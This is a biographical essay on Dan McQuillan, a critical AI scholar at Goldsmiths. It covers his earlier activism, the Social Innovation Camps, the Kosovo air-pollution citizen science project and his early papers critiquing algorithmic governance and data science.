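# Dan McQuillan: from particle physics to a critique of AI at Goldsmiths

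## From physics to digital campaigning

Dan McQuillan is a British academic at Goldsmiths, University of London, who wrote *Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He writes about the politics of machine learning, in which programs derive their rules from examples in data instead of having programmers write them. Most of what people now call AI works this way, including the large language models behind chatbots.

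In AI debates, McQuillan is usually known for his uncompromising position. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview* (2023), he discussed how AI is imposed on society from above and its roots in reactionary politics. That year he also submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. His Goldsmiths staff page, *Dr Dan McQuillan*, lists him as Lecturer in Creative and Social Computing. Newer biographies, such as those from Khoj and platform.coop, both titled *Dan McQuillan*, list him as Senior Lecturer in Critical AI.

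He came to this subject through particle physics, psychiatric wards, a refugee information site and the web team of a human rights organisation. Most of the public information about those years comes from the short author biographies that accompany his talks and articles. These biographies overlap heavily and contain almost no dates. Other people wrote accounts of two episodes at the time, the protests in Genoa in 2001 and the first Social Innovation Camp in 2008.

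### Physics, support work and advocacy

McQuillan has a physics degree from Oxford and a PhD in experimental particle physics from Imperial College London, according to Goldsmiths' departmental notice about his book *Resisting AI*. The biographies do not give the thesis title, its date or the experiment he worked on, and no library record of the thesis has been found.

The one possible trace of him is a "D McQuillan" listed among the 51 contributors to *Development of the ZEUS Central Tracking Detector* (Brooks, Bullock and colleagues, 1989). ZEUS was a detector at HERA, which collided electrons or positrons with protons in Hamburg, and Saxon had listed Imperial among the participating groups in 1987. But the 1989 record gives no first name or affiliation for this D McQuillan, who may be someone else.

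After his PhD he left physics for support work with people with learning disabilities. He also volunteered as a mental health advocate, informing people in psychiatric detention about their rights. The fullest account of this volunteering is one clause in an author biography, which the blog post *McQuillan on Disrupting AI* reproduces without naming its source.

Psychiatric detention means holding a person in hospital without their consent. In England and Wales it is governed by the Mental Health Act 1983, which gives patients rights such as asking a tribunal for discharge. These rights are of little use to patients who don't know about them. An advocate, who is independent of the clinical team, explains which power the hospital is using, how long it lasts and how to challenge it. The advocate also helps the patient put a case in meetings where everyone else has professional standing, but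 does not judge whether the diagnosis is right or what treatment would be best. Patients in England gained a statutory right to this help only in 2009. Before then, charities and volunteers did much of the work.

The job is therefore based on the idea that experts may hold power over a person, but that the person is still entitled to know their reasons and dispute them. The same idea appears in McQuillan's later work on algorithms. In a draft article, *Machine Learning, Mental Health and Eugenics*, he returned to psychiatry and addressed the prospect of software that predicts mental illness from smartphone use, fitness trackers and the tone of people's tweets. He contrasted the exactness of such systems with the inconsistencies that psychiatric labels conceal. He also drew on movements of mental health service users, who argue that medicine often treats trauma or distress as illness. The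 abstract does not mention his own time as an advocate, so the link between that work and the article is an inference.

### Multikulti

His next project in the biographies is a website. Monoskop's *Dan McQuillan*, an entry in a wiki for the arts and media studies, has the most detailed account of his early career. According to the entry, he founded Multikulti, a "community-led multilingual website" for asylum seekers and refugees that won a Social Innovations Award from the Global Ideas Bank.

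The site's own account is different. According to Multikulti's *About us* page, the idea came from community groups in Haringey, north London, and the London Advice Service Alliance (Lasa), a charity, managed the project. McQuillan's name does not appear on the page. The two accounts can both be true, since Lasa ran a pilot for a year before the full site, and a person who built or led that pilot could fairly call himself a founder, but nothing on the page confirms that McQuillan did. The safest reading is that he had a leading part in starting the project and shared its conception and management with others.

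Multikulti published advice on welfare law covering debt, employment, health, housing, immigration and welfare benefits. The advice was available in Albanian, Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Farsi, French, Gujarati, Somali, Spanish and Turkish. Refugees were an obvious audience, as was anyone in London who did not read English well and needed to deal with a landlord or a benefits office. The Haringey groups wanted it online because local agencies were each paying for or producing their own translations, which duplicated effort and went out of date. A shared website could be corrected once for everybody.

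A Somali reader may have no equivalent for "housing benefit", and a literal translation will not tell her whether she can claim it. Multikulti therefore gave the work to bilingual advisers, or to community translators who understood the clients' needs as well as both languages. An editorial group commissioned and edited the content, and a user group reported what agencies and members of the public thought of it. The New Opportunities Fund, which distributed National Lottery proceeds, funded the project.

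Multikulti was an early and partial case of participation in the sense that matters for McQuillan's later work, in which the people affected by a problem help to define it and work on it, and do more than supply data or opinions. Community groups defined the problem, and people from the language communities did skilled work on the answer. But the editorial group still decided what to publish, and the user group's formal role was to give feedback.

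### Genoa, 2001

McQuillan was also an activist. The biography in *McQuillan on Disrupting AI* lists the campaign against the Poll Tax, a flat-rate local tax that led to mass protests in Britain around 1990, along with environmental activism and the demonstrations against the G8 summit in Genoa in July 2001.

McQuillan's time in Genoa is publicly documented. His friend Norman Blair wrote a statement on 27 July 2001 that appears in Statewatch's *Genoa- Statements by two of the British people arrested*. The two men flew out together on 17 July and slept at the Diaz school, which the city council had provided as a base for demonstrators. Shortly before midnight on 21 July, the police raided the school and arrested 93 people. A Guardian article that Common Dreams (2008) republished also reports that McQuillan was in the building.

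The police announced charges against everyone inside for aggressive resistance to arrest and conspiracy to cause destruction. The Italian courts dismissed all the charges. Statewatch reported that the British detainees were released without charge after four days in custody, and that the arrests were ruled illegal. Italy then deported them, and its courts later found the deportation orders illegal too.

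In *Italy*, an article on the Genoa trials, Maccanico described the evidence behind the Diaz raid as fabricated because officers had brought a petrol bomb into the school themselves. The first trial over the raid ended with 13 of 29 defendants convicted and sentences totalling 35 years and seven months.

McQuillan's biography presents Genoa as part of an international movement for a different kind of globalisation, with justice for people and for the planet, and does not mention the raid. It therefore does not show that the "anti-fascist" in the subtitle of his 2022 book comes directly from that night, although the Guardian article dwelt on fascist songs and slogans among the police who held the detainees.

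### Amnesty International and other digital posts

After what the longer biography calls a stint in the NHS, McQuillan joined Amnesty International. According to Monoskop, he arrived as global web manager "just as web 2.0 was emerging", which suggests the mid-2000s, when sites built on users' contributions were new. He then set up a directorate of e-communications, and openDemocracy's *Dan McQuillan* lists him as its director. The biographies give no start or end dates for either job.

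He also led Amnesty's first delegation to the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy but cannot make binding decisions. The forum first met in 2006, so the delegation went that year or later. Internet policy was fairly new work for a human rights organisation. Amnesty had built its name on letters to governments about individual prisoners, but according to Monoskop, McQuillan had come to see the web itself as a key site of human rights struggles.

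He left with doubts about whether large organisations could campaign well online. When a-n, a British membership body for artists, interviewed him around January 2012 and asked for the secret of successful e-campaigning, he answered that it was serendipity. He said that small political acts on the internet merge into currents, and that these favour agile movements over traditional organisations "of any stripe". He gave no example of a campaign, so it is hard to tell how much this view came from his work at Amnesty.

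McQuillan held several shorter roles before and after his years at Amnesty. He was head of digital at Make Your Mark, a campaign to promote entrepreneurship, and at Media for Development, which worked with marginalised communities. He was also a director of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation.

### Social Innovation Camp

Social Innovation Camp was a weekend event where developers and people familiar with a social problem built a working web prototype in about 48 hours. The first took place in London in April 2008. Several people who attended wrote accounts of it, so the evidence for McQuillan's role, unusually, does not depend on his own biographies.

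One of them, the co-organiser Paul Miller, wrote in *Zonked*, a blog post from just after the weekend, that "Dan, Christian and I cooked up the idea", and gave Anna "almost all the credit" for making the event happen. A post on 100%Open by a supporter at Nesta, the British innovation body that backed the camp, gives their full names as Christian Ahlert and Anna Maybank. *Collaboration for change* (2008), a participant's account, also describes McQuillan as one of the initiators.

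The organisers had gathered about 80 ideas before the weekend and picked six. On the Friday, nearly a hundred people met at the Young Foundation in London. None of the teams had existed before that evening, so people labelled themselves and each other with stickers such as "coder", "troublemaker" and "connector". They then had a little over 40 hours to turn an idea into something that worked on a screen. At the closing Show and Tell session, they pitched it to a panel that had money to give. A participant who wrote for the New Statesman counted seven teams by then.

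Enabled by Design won the £2,000 first prize. It aimed to connect disabled people who struggled with common tasks to product designers who could make better tools, and to find investors to put those tools into production. The runner-up, Rate Your Prison, won £1,000 for a service to help prisoners' families with visits. Other teams worked on CVs for skilled migrants whose qualifications British employers overlooked, on sharing rarely used camping kit and power tools, and on coordinating care for older relatives.

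McQuillan explained the method in November 2011 to Hacks/Hackers London, a meet-up for journalists and programmers. Belam's notes on the talk are in *Hackovation* (2011). By then a camp usually attracted more than 200 ideas, of which about six went forward. The organisers invited people instead of selling tickets so that they could balance the skills in the room, and they wanted philosophers and marketing people as well as coders. McQuillan said that software engineers ordinarily build from a long specification, but at a camp they have to explain their work to people who know the problem and can object.

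McQuillan explained the belief behind this when a-n asked how web technologies could bring about positive change: "They allow us to hack concepts and problems at the ..." To hack here means to take something apart and rework it with whatever is at hand. Wibi.it, one of the 2008 prototypes, may illustrate what he meant. Its team built a tool that let a phone read a product's barcode and call up information pooled by other shoppers, so that people could make informed choices. The team then had to decide what an informed choice was. Some shoppers wanted to trace bananas back to the farm, while others wanted to know whether Amazon sold the same thing for less, and a screen two inches wide could not show everything. Within a weekend, the people writing the software found that their practical problem had become a question about values.

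In the 2011 talk, McQuillan said he thought the camps worked because they copied a basic principle of the internet, combining capabilities from many sources to achieve more than the sum of the parts. Quick prototypes got projects running much faster than the long programmes of charities and campaign groups. He also applied the idea to politics, describing the Occupy protesters as "prototyping" the life they wanted to see. He compared the crowd in Cairo's Tahrir Square, which had organised its own services, to an open source project, in which volunteers write and share software without a central manager.

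Belam did not accept this last step. Without the example of Linux, the Jarrow marchers of 1936 found beds along their route through spontaneous local support, and the rebels of 1381 knew that marching into London would draw attention to their grievances. Belam argued that, if anything, open source imitates much older ways of organising, and that technology enables protest without determining it. The objection is a good one, and it applies beyond protests. If people could always organise themselves like this, the success of a camp may owe less to the internet than to a few organisers who chose the participants carefully.

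In the accounts from 2008, the supporter from Nesta was impressed by how much "limited organisation" could unleash. Miller, who had helped to organise the event, said that it only looked freeform and that a lot of thought had gone into the format and the exact mix of people. The camps were participatory in that anyone could propose an idea, but the organisers decided which problems got a team and who was in the room. The New Statesman writer described the crowd as well-meaning programmers, designers and social entrepreneurs. The published accounts do not record how many prisoners' families or unemployed migrants took part.

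McQuillan seems to have seen the gap himself. When a-n asked about his use of "participatory digital innovation" to empower marginalised communities, he answered that participatory development and digital innovation had "yet to consummate their union". The interviewer placed this work at Make Your Mark, but Monoskop places it at Media for Development. He allowed two exceptions, and did not include the camps, which he had been running for four years. One exception was Savvy Chavvy, a social network for young Gypsies and Travellers, which he put down to luck. The other was Apps for Good, a programme in which young people design apps for problems they know. He saw in it the spirit of Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who wanted poor students to analyse their own situation instead of absorbing a teacher's account of it.

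Monoskop names Enabled by Design, The Good Gym and MyPolice as successful projects. The Good Gym paired people who wanted exercise with isolated older people who needed an errand done or some company, and MyPolice collected public feedback on the police. Only Enabled by Design came from the first weekend. When a-n asked McQuillan for his favourites, they included the other two and a text-message service that helped homeless people find local support, but none of the seven prototypes from April 2008. Neither list gives figures for users or money, so they are better evidence of what he valued than of what lasted. He told the Hacks/Hackers audience that the best ideas had come from frustration, for instance with shoddy living aids or with having no way to give the NHS feedback as a patient.

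McQuillan also took the format abroad, running camps in Georgia, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, according to Goldsmiths, and in Sarajevo, according to Khoj. He told the London meet-up that people in Bratislava and Kyrgyzstan were trying to solve many of the same problems as the British teams, but that state computing was less developed there, so participants had to provide much more of the infrastructure and data themselves. British teams could often start from information the state already held. Collecting data was also the core of a project that McQuillan co-founded in Kosovo, where politically excluded young people measured pollution levels and tried to get air quality onto the national agenda, according to the biography in *McQuillan on Disrupting AI*.

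## Measuring air pollution with young people in Kosovo

Science for Change Kosovo began in 2014 as an offshoot of the Social Innovation Camps there. At the first camp, 80 young people developed six projects, according to UNICEF USA's *Empowering youth to generate new ideas at Innovations Lab Kosovo*. TechChange (2014) listed McQuillan among the experts who worked with the teams at the third camp. He later wrote in *Science for Change Kosovo (SfCK)*, an essay for the citizen data initiative DataShift, that the camps had given the new project credibility and working partnerships. The UNICEF Innovations Lab in Prishtina had hosted the camps, the participants came from the Peer Educators Network, a youth organisation, and many of the coders belonged to a local free software group.

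The lab and the network were also two of the five founders listed in Making Sense's *Pollution hotspots in Prishtina* (2017). The other three were Transitions Online, Internet Artizans and the Prosperity Initiative in Kosovo. The Czech foreign ministry and UNICEF's Kosovo office supported the work.

McQuillan co-founded the project, according to his biography at The Conversation, and was its "science & technical lead", according to his biography for transmediale, a Berlin arts festival. Other documents confirm that he was closely involved. He reviewed a European Commission report on the later stages for the Peer Educators Network and was one of 23 authors of a toolkit based on those stages. But he did not run the project alone. Ron Salaj was the coordinator when the freelance writer Jason Tashea reported on its first year, in an article that does not mention McQuillan.

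Kosovo burns lignite, a soft and dirty coal, in two ageing power stations just outside Prishtina. The project's partners all quote a January 2013 World Bank report on the deaths caused by this and other pollution, but Making Sense gives the figure as 852 premature deaths a year and the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Science for Change* gives 835. Tashea reported that the state's environmental agency had three staff dedicated to air quality. Salaj told him that the ministry either withheld its data or released selected parts in formats few people could understand.

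### The "radical" kind of citizen science

Citizen science is research in which people who are not professional scientists take part, usually by collecting data. Volunteers have counted birds at Christmas for the National Audubon Society since 1900, and others look through telescope images online for signs of new planets. In these projects, scientists choose the question and analyse the data.

*Making Sense Framework and Assessment of Participatory Strategies* (Scott, Woods and colleagues, 2017), the Commission report that McQuillan reviewed, calls this the contributory model. In a collaborative project, volunteers also help to refine the design and analyse the results. In a co-created project, they share most of the steps with scientists from the start. McQuillan claimed that the Kosovo project was co-created and called this approach "radical", because people from the affected communities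 were to frame the questions, design the data collection, analyse the data and interpret the results.

He also argued on practical grounds that people who live in a place know things about its air that a fixed station cannot record. Official monitoring relies on a few such stations and uses models to fill the gaps between them. This produces city-wide averages, but a person's exposure depends on which streets she walks down and what she does all day.

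### The first year

The project started with a design weekend at the UNICEF lab in June 2014. Young people came from three places with different problems. Plemetina lies beside the power stations and has a large Roma population. Prishtina is downwind of them and also has heavy traffic. Drenas is near Ferronikeli, a nickel smelter.

One of the team's two main instruments was the Smart Citizen Kit, a cheap electronic sensor built on open-source hardware. It measured nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide, along with temperature, humidity and noise, and sent a reading to the internet every second. The team imagined a live pollution map and automatic tweets to members of parliament whenever levels passed the EU limit.

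A diffusion tube is much simpler. It is a small plastic tube, open at one end, with a chemical at the other that absorbs nitrogen dioxide. Volunteers fix it to a wall or lamp post, leave it for some weeks and send it to a laboratory, which measures how much gas the chemical has absorbed. This gives the average concentration over the whole period, but doesn't show how it changed from day to day. The tubes are cheap and have no electronics to go wrong.

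The two instruments were meant to make up for each other's faults. Nobody had calibrated the kits by checking them against a trusted measurement and working out how to correct their readings, so the team put kits and tubes side by side. For example, if a kit's readings averaged 40 over a month and the tube beside it showed 50, the team could multiply the kit's readings by 1.25.

Calibrating the kits against the tubes didn't work because the kits produced severe spikes. Suppose a kit gives eight invented readings, in micrograms per cubic metre: 38, 41, 40, 39, 42, 40, 600 and 40. The average is 40 without the 600 and 110 with it. If the tube beside the kit shows 50, the first average implies that the kit reads too low and its readings should be multiplied by 1.25. The second implies that it reads more than twice too high and its readings should be multiplied by about 0.45. An ordinary reading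 of 40 would be corrected to 50 or to about 18, depending on whether the 600 is included.

Deleting the spike is safe only if a fault caused it. A lorry idling under the sensor also causes a spike, and the tube absorbs the lorry's exhaust too, so deleting a real spike from the kit's data creates a new error. There was also very little to calibrate against, because the volunteers collected tubes over only three monthly cycles. That gives three comparisons for each kit, enough to check the general level of its readings but not whether it measures hourly changes correctly.

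Josh Harvey, a lead at the UNICEF lab, had told Tashea that "the technology is reliable" and that the project was looking for trends. McQuillan was more candid later, calling the loss of the live data "a real shame" and saying that the spikes had ruined the comparison with the tubes. He was much happier with the fieldwork. The young people organised themselves, and a large group of young Roma installed and monitored the devices in Plemetina.

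### Nitrogen dioxide in Prishtina

The tubes gave the project its first real findings. McQuillan wrote that they seemed to have located hotspots in Prishtina that were missing from the government's data, with levels far above the legal limit. In a second round in the winter of 2015–16, parts of the city centre were above 65 micrograms per cubic metre in December, and the centre was still above 65 in January and February. By September 2016 the readings ranged from 45 to 65. The worst area was a triangle between the bus station, the Grand Hotel and the Sunny Hill neighbourhood.

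Making Sense compared these figures with 40, which it described as the average that the EU and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended, but it did not say what period the average covered. In EU law, 40 is the limit for the average over a calendar year. It was also the WHO's annual guideline until 2021, when the WHO cut it to 10. Nitrogen dioxide is usually highest in winter, so neither a December reading of 65 nor the claim that winter values reached three times the recommended level shows that a street broke the annual limit.

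Even so, the limit was probably exceeded. If a street averaged 65 from December to February, the other nine months would have to average less than 32 to bring the annual average down to 40. The lowest figure Making Sense reported for September, one of the cleaner months, was 45. Confirming that the limit was exceeded would require a full year of tube measurements at the same spots.

### Particulates and the Making Sense pilots

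In 2015, the project also began measuring particulates, or fine dust. The smallest, known as PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across and reach deep into the lungs. Most of this work took place under Making Sense, an EU-funded project that ran nine trials of citizen sensing in Amsterdam, Barcelona and Kosovo in 2016 and 2017. The Peer Educators Network was its partner in Kosovo.

This time the team took calibration more seriously. It asked the environmental agency and the city of Prishtina for help, and both responded positively but did nothing. The volunteers went instead to the US Embassy, which had two professional monitors that collect dust on a filter and measure how much radiation the dust blocks. The volunteers ran their portable sensors beside the monitors for whole days at a time, so they could compare the readings hour by hour, which had never been possible with the tubes.

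A strategy paper for the volunteers' assembly, which Scott and colleagues reproduce, told volunteers to judge exposure by averages, since a high level for a few seconds does not matter much. It also told them to write down what caused each spike, such as a lorry going uphill, because that could reveal a source of pollution.

The WHO guideline for PM2.5 was then 25 micrograms per cubic metre over 24 hours, but the volunteers usually measured for much less time than that. The paper therefore proposed a rule of thumb that if a street averaged more than 50 micrograms for an hour, it was fair to say that people there were breathing unhealthy air. That is a sensible basis for a warning, though an hourly average cannot prove that the air exceeded the guideline.

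The first pilot began with measurements all over Kosovo and narrowed to Prishtina. The second concentrated on Faik Konica, a school in the city centre. It included 74 measurement sessions in the school grounds and other parts of the city, and 15 inside the building. The third moved to the towns around the power stations. Residents of Obilic said their breathing got worse after ten at night, and the volunteers used this to plan further measurements. They added Krushevc after local people reported pollution coming directly from the power stations.

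An ecology student, Adhurim Hoxha, proposed and led a survey of lichens, which die back in dirty air. Woods, Balestrini and colleagues (2018) report in *Citizen Sensing*, the toolkit that McQuillan co-wrote, that the survey found less lichen diversity closer to the power stations and along the roads to Prishtina. They conclude that the third pilot proved the stations were still polluting. The lichens are good supporting evidence, but the pattern along the roads suggests that traffic was polluting the air too.

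These pilots came closer to the radical model than the first year did. Scott and colleagues count 43 members, aged 17 to 30, in committees for research, education and campaigning. A monthly general assembly made decisions by consensus. Paid staff often drafted the proposals, but the members could change them, and the assembly itself chose new targets such as buses and the hospital. Of McQuillan's earlier work, this assembly most resembles the people's councils he later proposed for machine learning. However, most members lived in Prishtina and many were students, so the people living nearest the power stations were a minority in the assembly.

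### Political effects

The project's data from Drenas went into reports to a parliamentary commission, and the environment ministry took Ferronikeli to court. McQuillan mentioned both but did not claim that one caused the other. He said that the developments were "heavily enmeshed in party political battles" and that this made everyone else cynical.

The state also had its own evidence. The environmental agency's report on the area for 2015 described large amounts of dust and gases from the smelting furnaces, according to KosovaLive, and the company paid a laboratory in Skopje to monitor its emissions. The volunteers may have added to the pressure for a case, but there is no sign that the case depended on them. The outcome of the case does not seem to be on the public record. The plant closed in October 2021, but Baliu and Hoti (2023), in *Kosovo*, attribute the closure to energy prices,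 and the plant reopened in June 2023.

The project more plausibly opened up official data. During its campaign in the winter of 2016–17, the environmental agency began to publish its measurements regularly and released those it had held back since 2013. In May 2017 the volunteers announced that no new data had appeared since December. Four days later, after some discussion, the ministry published the data for the missing months. The timing strongly suggests that the campaign played a part.

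In *Air quality information management, behaviour change and communication services*, the agency's Mentor Shala describes a separate project, funded by the Millennium Challenge Corporation (a US government aid agency), to put air data on a website and a mobile app. That project may have done more than the volunteers to give the public permanent access to the data.

The larger claims are harder to check. Woods and colleagues credit the Kosovo campaign with a newly proposed air quality law but give no details of it. The partners' final report to the EU, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, claims demonstrations, media attention "and even policy change" across the three cities. Scott and colleagues date the first protests over air pollution to November 2016. But Tashea noted that the air in Kosovo is dirty enough to see in winter, and people may have protested because they could see the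 pollution. All these assessments come from organisations that ran Making Sense. There appears to be no independent evaluation of the project, and no study of whether it improved the air or whether the volunteers stayed active.

### Data, power and counterculture

McQuillan had doubts about this kind of work while he was still doing it. In the DataShift essay he wrote that there was no obvious link between data and agency, meaning people's ability to act. He also denied that participation is the same as empowerment. Many sensing projects assume that people who measure their air will take responsibility for it and find solutions. McQuillan thought this could go badly wrong, with a "smart city" giving its residents a duty to measure their surroundings while becoming less democratic overall.

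McQuillan worried that a good measurement could reach Kosovo's parliament and change nothing, because he thought elites and oligarchs had captured ordinary politics there. He hoped to learn from a campaign in neighbouring Macedonia, where mass protests had followed a leak about pollution from a power plant. Volunteers there had not needed sensors to get the information.

A project in Antwerp offers evidence against McQuillan's argument. Thousands of residents there, and later across Flanders, measured nitrogen dioxide outside their homes, and the Climate and Clean Air Coalition credits the project with influencing the city's political debate. This suggests that collecting data can matter when large numbers of people take part, even if they do little else. But Antwerp's politicians had to worry about voters, and McQuillan's point was that data has little effect without that pressure.

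He had set out the theory behind these doubts in *The Countercultural Potential of Citizen Science* (2014), an article from the project's first year. He argued that most citizen science is meant to be respectable, and that it helps make science look legitimate by involving the public without challenging science's authority. He contrasted it with Science for the People, a movement that young American physicists started in opposition to the Vietnam War. Its members gave technical help to the Black Panthers' street clinics and argued that science was never neutral.

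McQuillan then questioned that authority directly. Scientists say that anyone who repeats an experiment will get the same result, yet only 11 per cent of the landmark cancer studies in one review could be reproduced. He admitted that this might be an extreme case. It is also awkward for his argument, because other scientists found the problem by repeating the experiments.

His alternative was "nomadic science", a term from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. It means empirical work tied to a particular place, with no claim that its findings apply everywhere. It can treat people's experience as knowledge, and it starts from a criticism of power. He said the project in Kosovo was testing this by starting its investigations from Paulo Freire's teaching methods. He also recalled the 2001 protests in Genoa, where he had been moved to hear very different groups agree to support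 each other's tactics. He wanted a science with the same tolerance to exist alongside established science.

The two were hard to keep apart in the fieldwork. The volunteers decided where and when to measure using residents' reports about the night air in Obilic, which are a fair example of nomadic science. But to convince a ministry, they needed numbers that officials could not dismiss. Their strategy paper warned that opponents of change would otherwise say "your measurements can't be trusted". McQuillan, the former experimental physicist, agreed on this point. He wrote in the DataShift essay that citizen data needs a baseline verified in the laboratory and in the field to mean anything at all.

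## Goldsmiths and the first papers on algorithms

McQuillan was already a lecturer at Goldsmiths when he worked in Kosovo. The earliest dated evidence of the job is *new Goldsmiths MA/MSc in Creating Social Media*, a June 2011 message to the nettime mailing list that he signed as Lecturer in Creative and Social Computing. He may have started earlier. He still works there, according to Goldsmiths' *People in the School of Computing*.

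In 2011, early in his job at Goldsmiths, McQuillan was teaching students to build social media for campaigns. By 2018 he was arguing that machine learning could put people beyond the protection of the law, and he wanted assemblies of the people affected to oppose it.

### Teaching the social web

At first, "creative and social computing" meant writing software for the social web and studying what people did with it. The computing department and the Centre for Cultural Studies ran the master's programme together from the autumn of 2011. Bachmann (2011) called it a "collaborative crash-course in hacktivism", or hacking for political ends, in *MA in Creating Social Media*. Students who could not program started with a one-month boot camp. The programme taught students to build social media tools, research how people used them and find the assumptions hidden in software. According to Monoskop,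 McQuillan also taught a module in social media campaigning. His *MA/MSc in Creating Social Media at Goldsmiths* (2013), posted that March, described the programme as in its third year.

He tried out a 20-week undergraduate course, Social Computing, in 2011–12. He sent the syllabus to a mailing list for internet researchers, and it is included in a reply by Herman (2012), *teaching social computing / critical social media?* The course began with web 2.0, then covered open source software, crowdfunding, open data and 3D printing, with two weeks on civic hacking. Only two weeks had openly critical titles, "the dark side of social networks" and "critical theory".

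He was optimistic about government too. In a Guardian article, reported on the Goldsmiths computing blog, he suggested that prototyping could be "the new policy", because a team could now build a trial solution faster than it could fill in a funding application.

His later courses include Ethical Computing and Critical AI, according to Goldsmiths. By 2018, his biography for transmediale listed "data luddism" and algorithm auditing among his research subjects.

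By his 2015 paper, McQuillan had come to see the data that people left on the social web as a means of governing them. One of the paper's main targets is Tim O'Reilly, the publisher who popularised the term "web 2.0" and was by then promoting "algorithmic regulation". Under this approach, governments would handle social problems much as email companies handle spam, by measuring behaviour constantly and adjusting the rules automatically.

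### Algorithmic States of Exception

In a state of exception, an authority that gets its power from the law suspends the law. For example, a government may use an emergency power in its constitution to detain people without trial. It acts under the constitution while removing the protection the constitution gives. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben described this position as "being-outside and yet belonging". His examples include the Third Reich and the detention camp at Guantanamo Bay. People in a state of exception face what he calls "force-of" law, meaning that officials can coerce them as if by law, though no law limits the officials.

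McQuillan (2015), in *Algorithmic States of Exception*, applied this idea to decisions that institutions make from correlations in data. His argument has four steps:

1. Organisations now collect data before they know what they will ask of it. A traditional database keeps people in tables with fixed columns, so its designers must anticipate the questions. Newer "NoSQL" databases have no fixed tables. A company that has stored profile photos can decide years later to search them by eye colour. McQuillan held online advertising as responsible for this collection as the intelligence agencies.
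2. Programs search the data for correlations and use them to predict what people will do. A correlation can help with prediction without explaining anything. Some predictions will be wrong, and even someone with all the data may be unable to say why the program picked out a particular person.
3. Institutions act on the predictions before the person has done anything. Police in Chicago drew up a "heat list" of 420 people whom an analysis linked to future shootings, based on factors such as their arrests and associates. A commander then visited them at home. At least one man worried that his neighbours would take him for an informer.
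4. These actions can have the force of law while escaping its tests. A fair hearing requires open reasons, which the program cannot supply. Privacy law requires a line between public and private, which the collection of data ignores.

McQuillan concluded that appeals to privacy and data protection might be a useful tactic but were futile "as a strategy". He looked for resistance that did not depend on law, drawing on the philosopher Walter Benjamin. His best example is the eighteenth-century English food riots, in which crowds seized grain, sold it at a price they thought fair and often gave the owners the money. He saw something similar in cryptoparties, where people teach one another to encrypt their messages and so make mass surveillance more expensive. But encryption would have done little for the people on the heat list, because the police already had their arrest records.

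An obvious objection is that law also governs automated decisions. European law had restricted decisions based solely on automated processing since 1995, and McQuillan accepted that American parole officers used prediction software "within a legal context".

Another of his examples, the US no-fly list, is weaker than he suggests. He cites a report from the trial brought by Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian academic. The court found that an FBI agent had put her on the list by ticking the wrong boxes on a form, and in January 2014 the judge ordered the government to correct its records. Her listing was a clerical error that involved no prediction, and the law did provide a remedy.

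But she needed lawyers to get the remedy, and it came nine years after police stopped her at San Francisco airport. This supports a more modest version of McQuillan's argument, that legal rights are of little use to people who cannot find out about a decision or afford to challenge it.

Later events also count against the word "futile". In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that scored people for the risk of welfare fraud, partly because nobody outside government could check how it worked. McQuillan had expected this kind of secrecy to defeat the law.

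### Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism

In *Algorithmic paranoia and the convivial alternative* (2016), McQuillan argued that officials trust these doubtful predictions because they draw their authority from science. He developed this argument in *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism*, published online in 2017 and in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in 2018.

He started with how machine learning works, using the example of a program that sorts tumours into malignant and benign. The program gets the patient's age, the tumour's length and the correct diagnosis for thousands of past cases. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted values to get a total, *z*. Logistic regression, the method in his example, then turns *z* into a probability:

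*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a total of 3 gives about 95 per cent. During training, the program adjusts the weights until its probabilities fit the known diagnoses as closely as possible. McQuillan argued that programmers choose this S-shaped curve because it works well, and that the biology of tumours does not require it.

He went too far in saying that the curve tends to remove the ambiguous middle ground. A total of 0.5 gives 62 per cent, which is ambiguous. The ambiguity disappears when a hospital or a court sets a cut-off and treats everyone above it alike.

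Platonism, as McQuillan used the term, is the belief that a perfect and unchanging order lies behind the world of the senses. For example, theorems about circles are exactly true even though no circle drawn in pencil is perfectly round. Neoplatonists therefore treated mathematics as a route from the visible world to the real one.

Following the historian Thomas Kuhn, McQuillan found this belief at the origin of modern physics, when Copernicus and Galileo trusted a mathematical order over the evidence of their senses. Copernicus's first, simple system of circles around the Sun predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old Earth-centred one, and he had to add complications to match it. He kept the idea because of its mathematical symmetry. Galileo then had to explain why people on a moving Earth feel no gale and why falling objects do not drop behind. He argued that everything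 on the Earth shares its motion, so nobody notices it.

McQuillan argued that data science repeats this move by considering a person's experience only where it has left data. The resulting pattern can then carry more weight than what she says about herself. He reversed the disability movement's slogan "nothing about us without us" to describe the aim as knowing "everything about me, without me".

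McQuillan admitted that data scientists claim to find only correlations, not a truer reality, but he thought institutions treated the results as superior knowledge anyway. The word "machinic" in the title refers to how the results lead directly to action. A social worker who receives a score for the risk of child abuse has little time to question it. McQuillan feared what Hannah Arendt called "thoughtlessness", in which officials such as Adolf Eichmann could take part in atrocities without judging what they did.

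Good practitioners can answer this criticism by testing a model's predictions on data they held back and discarding the model if it fails, however elegant it is. Copernicus kept his theory when it predicted badly, so by this measure the data scientists are less Platonist than he was. McQuillan partly agreed. He wrote that machine learning could add a lot of value in a carefully designed tool for clinical decisions, and he did not want critics to abandon its methods.

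Testing also has a limit that supports McQuillan's argument, because it compares predictions with records that may be biased. A program that predicts crime usually learns from arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol, so it can pass every test and still send the police back to the same streets. Poor measurement and deference to experts are enough to explain this serious problem, and it is not clear what Neoplatonism adds to the explanation.

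Footnotes2Plato's *In Defense of Participatory Platonism* (2025) also criticizes the label, distinguishing "vulgar" from "authentic" Platonism. McQuillan had partly guarded against this criticism by setting aside what Plato himself believed.

McQuillan turned to physics again for an alternative. Niels Bohr held that the property measured in a quantum experiment belongs to the whole arrangement of particle and apparatus, and was not simply there in the particle beforehand. The philosopher Karen Barad extended this to social life, arguing that practices of measurement help produce what they measure.

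The "troubled families" programme, which McQuillan had discussed in 2015, is an example of what this could mean. The British government used data to put families in that category and gave each one a keyworker, whose visits changed the family's life and produced more data about it. Bohr's work serves here as an analogy and not as evidence, since the claim that a label changes how officials treat people doesn't depend on quantum mechanics.

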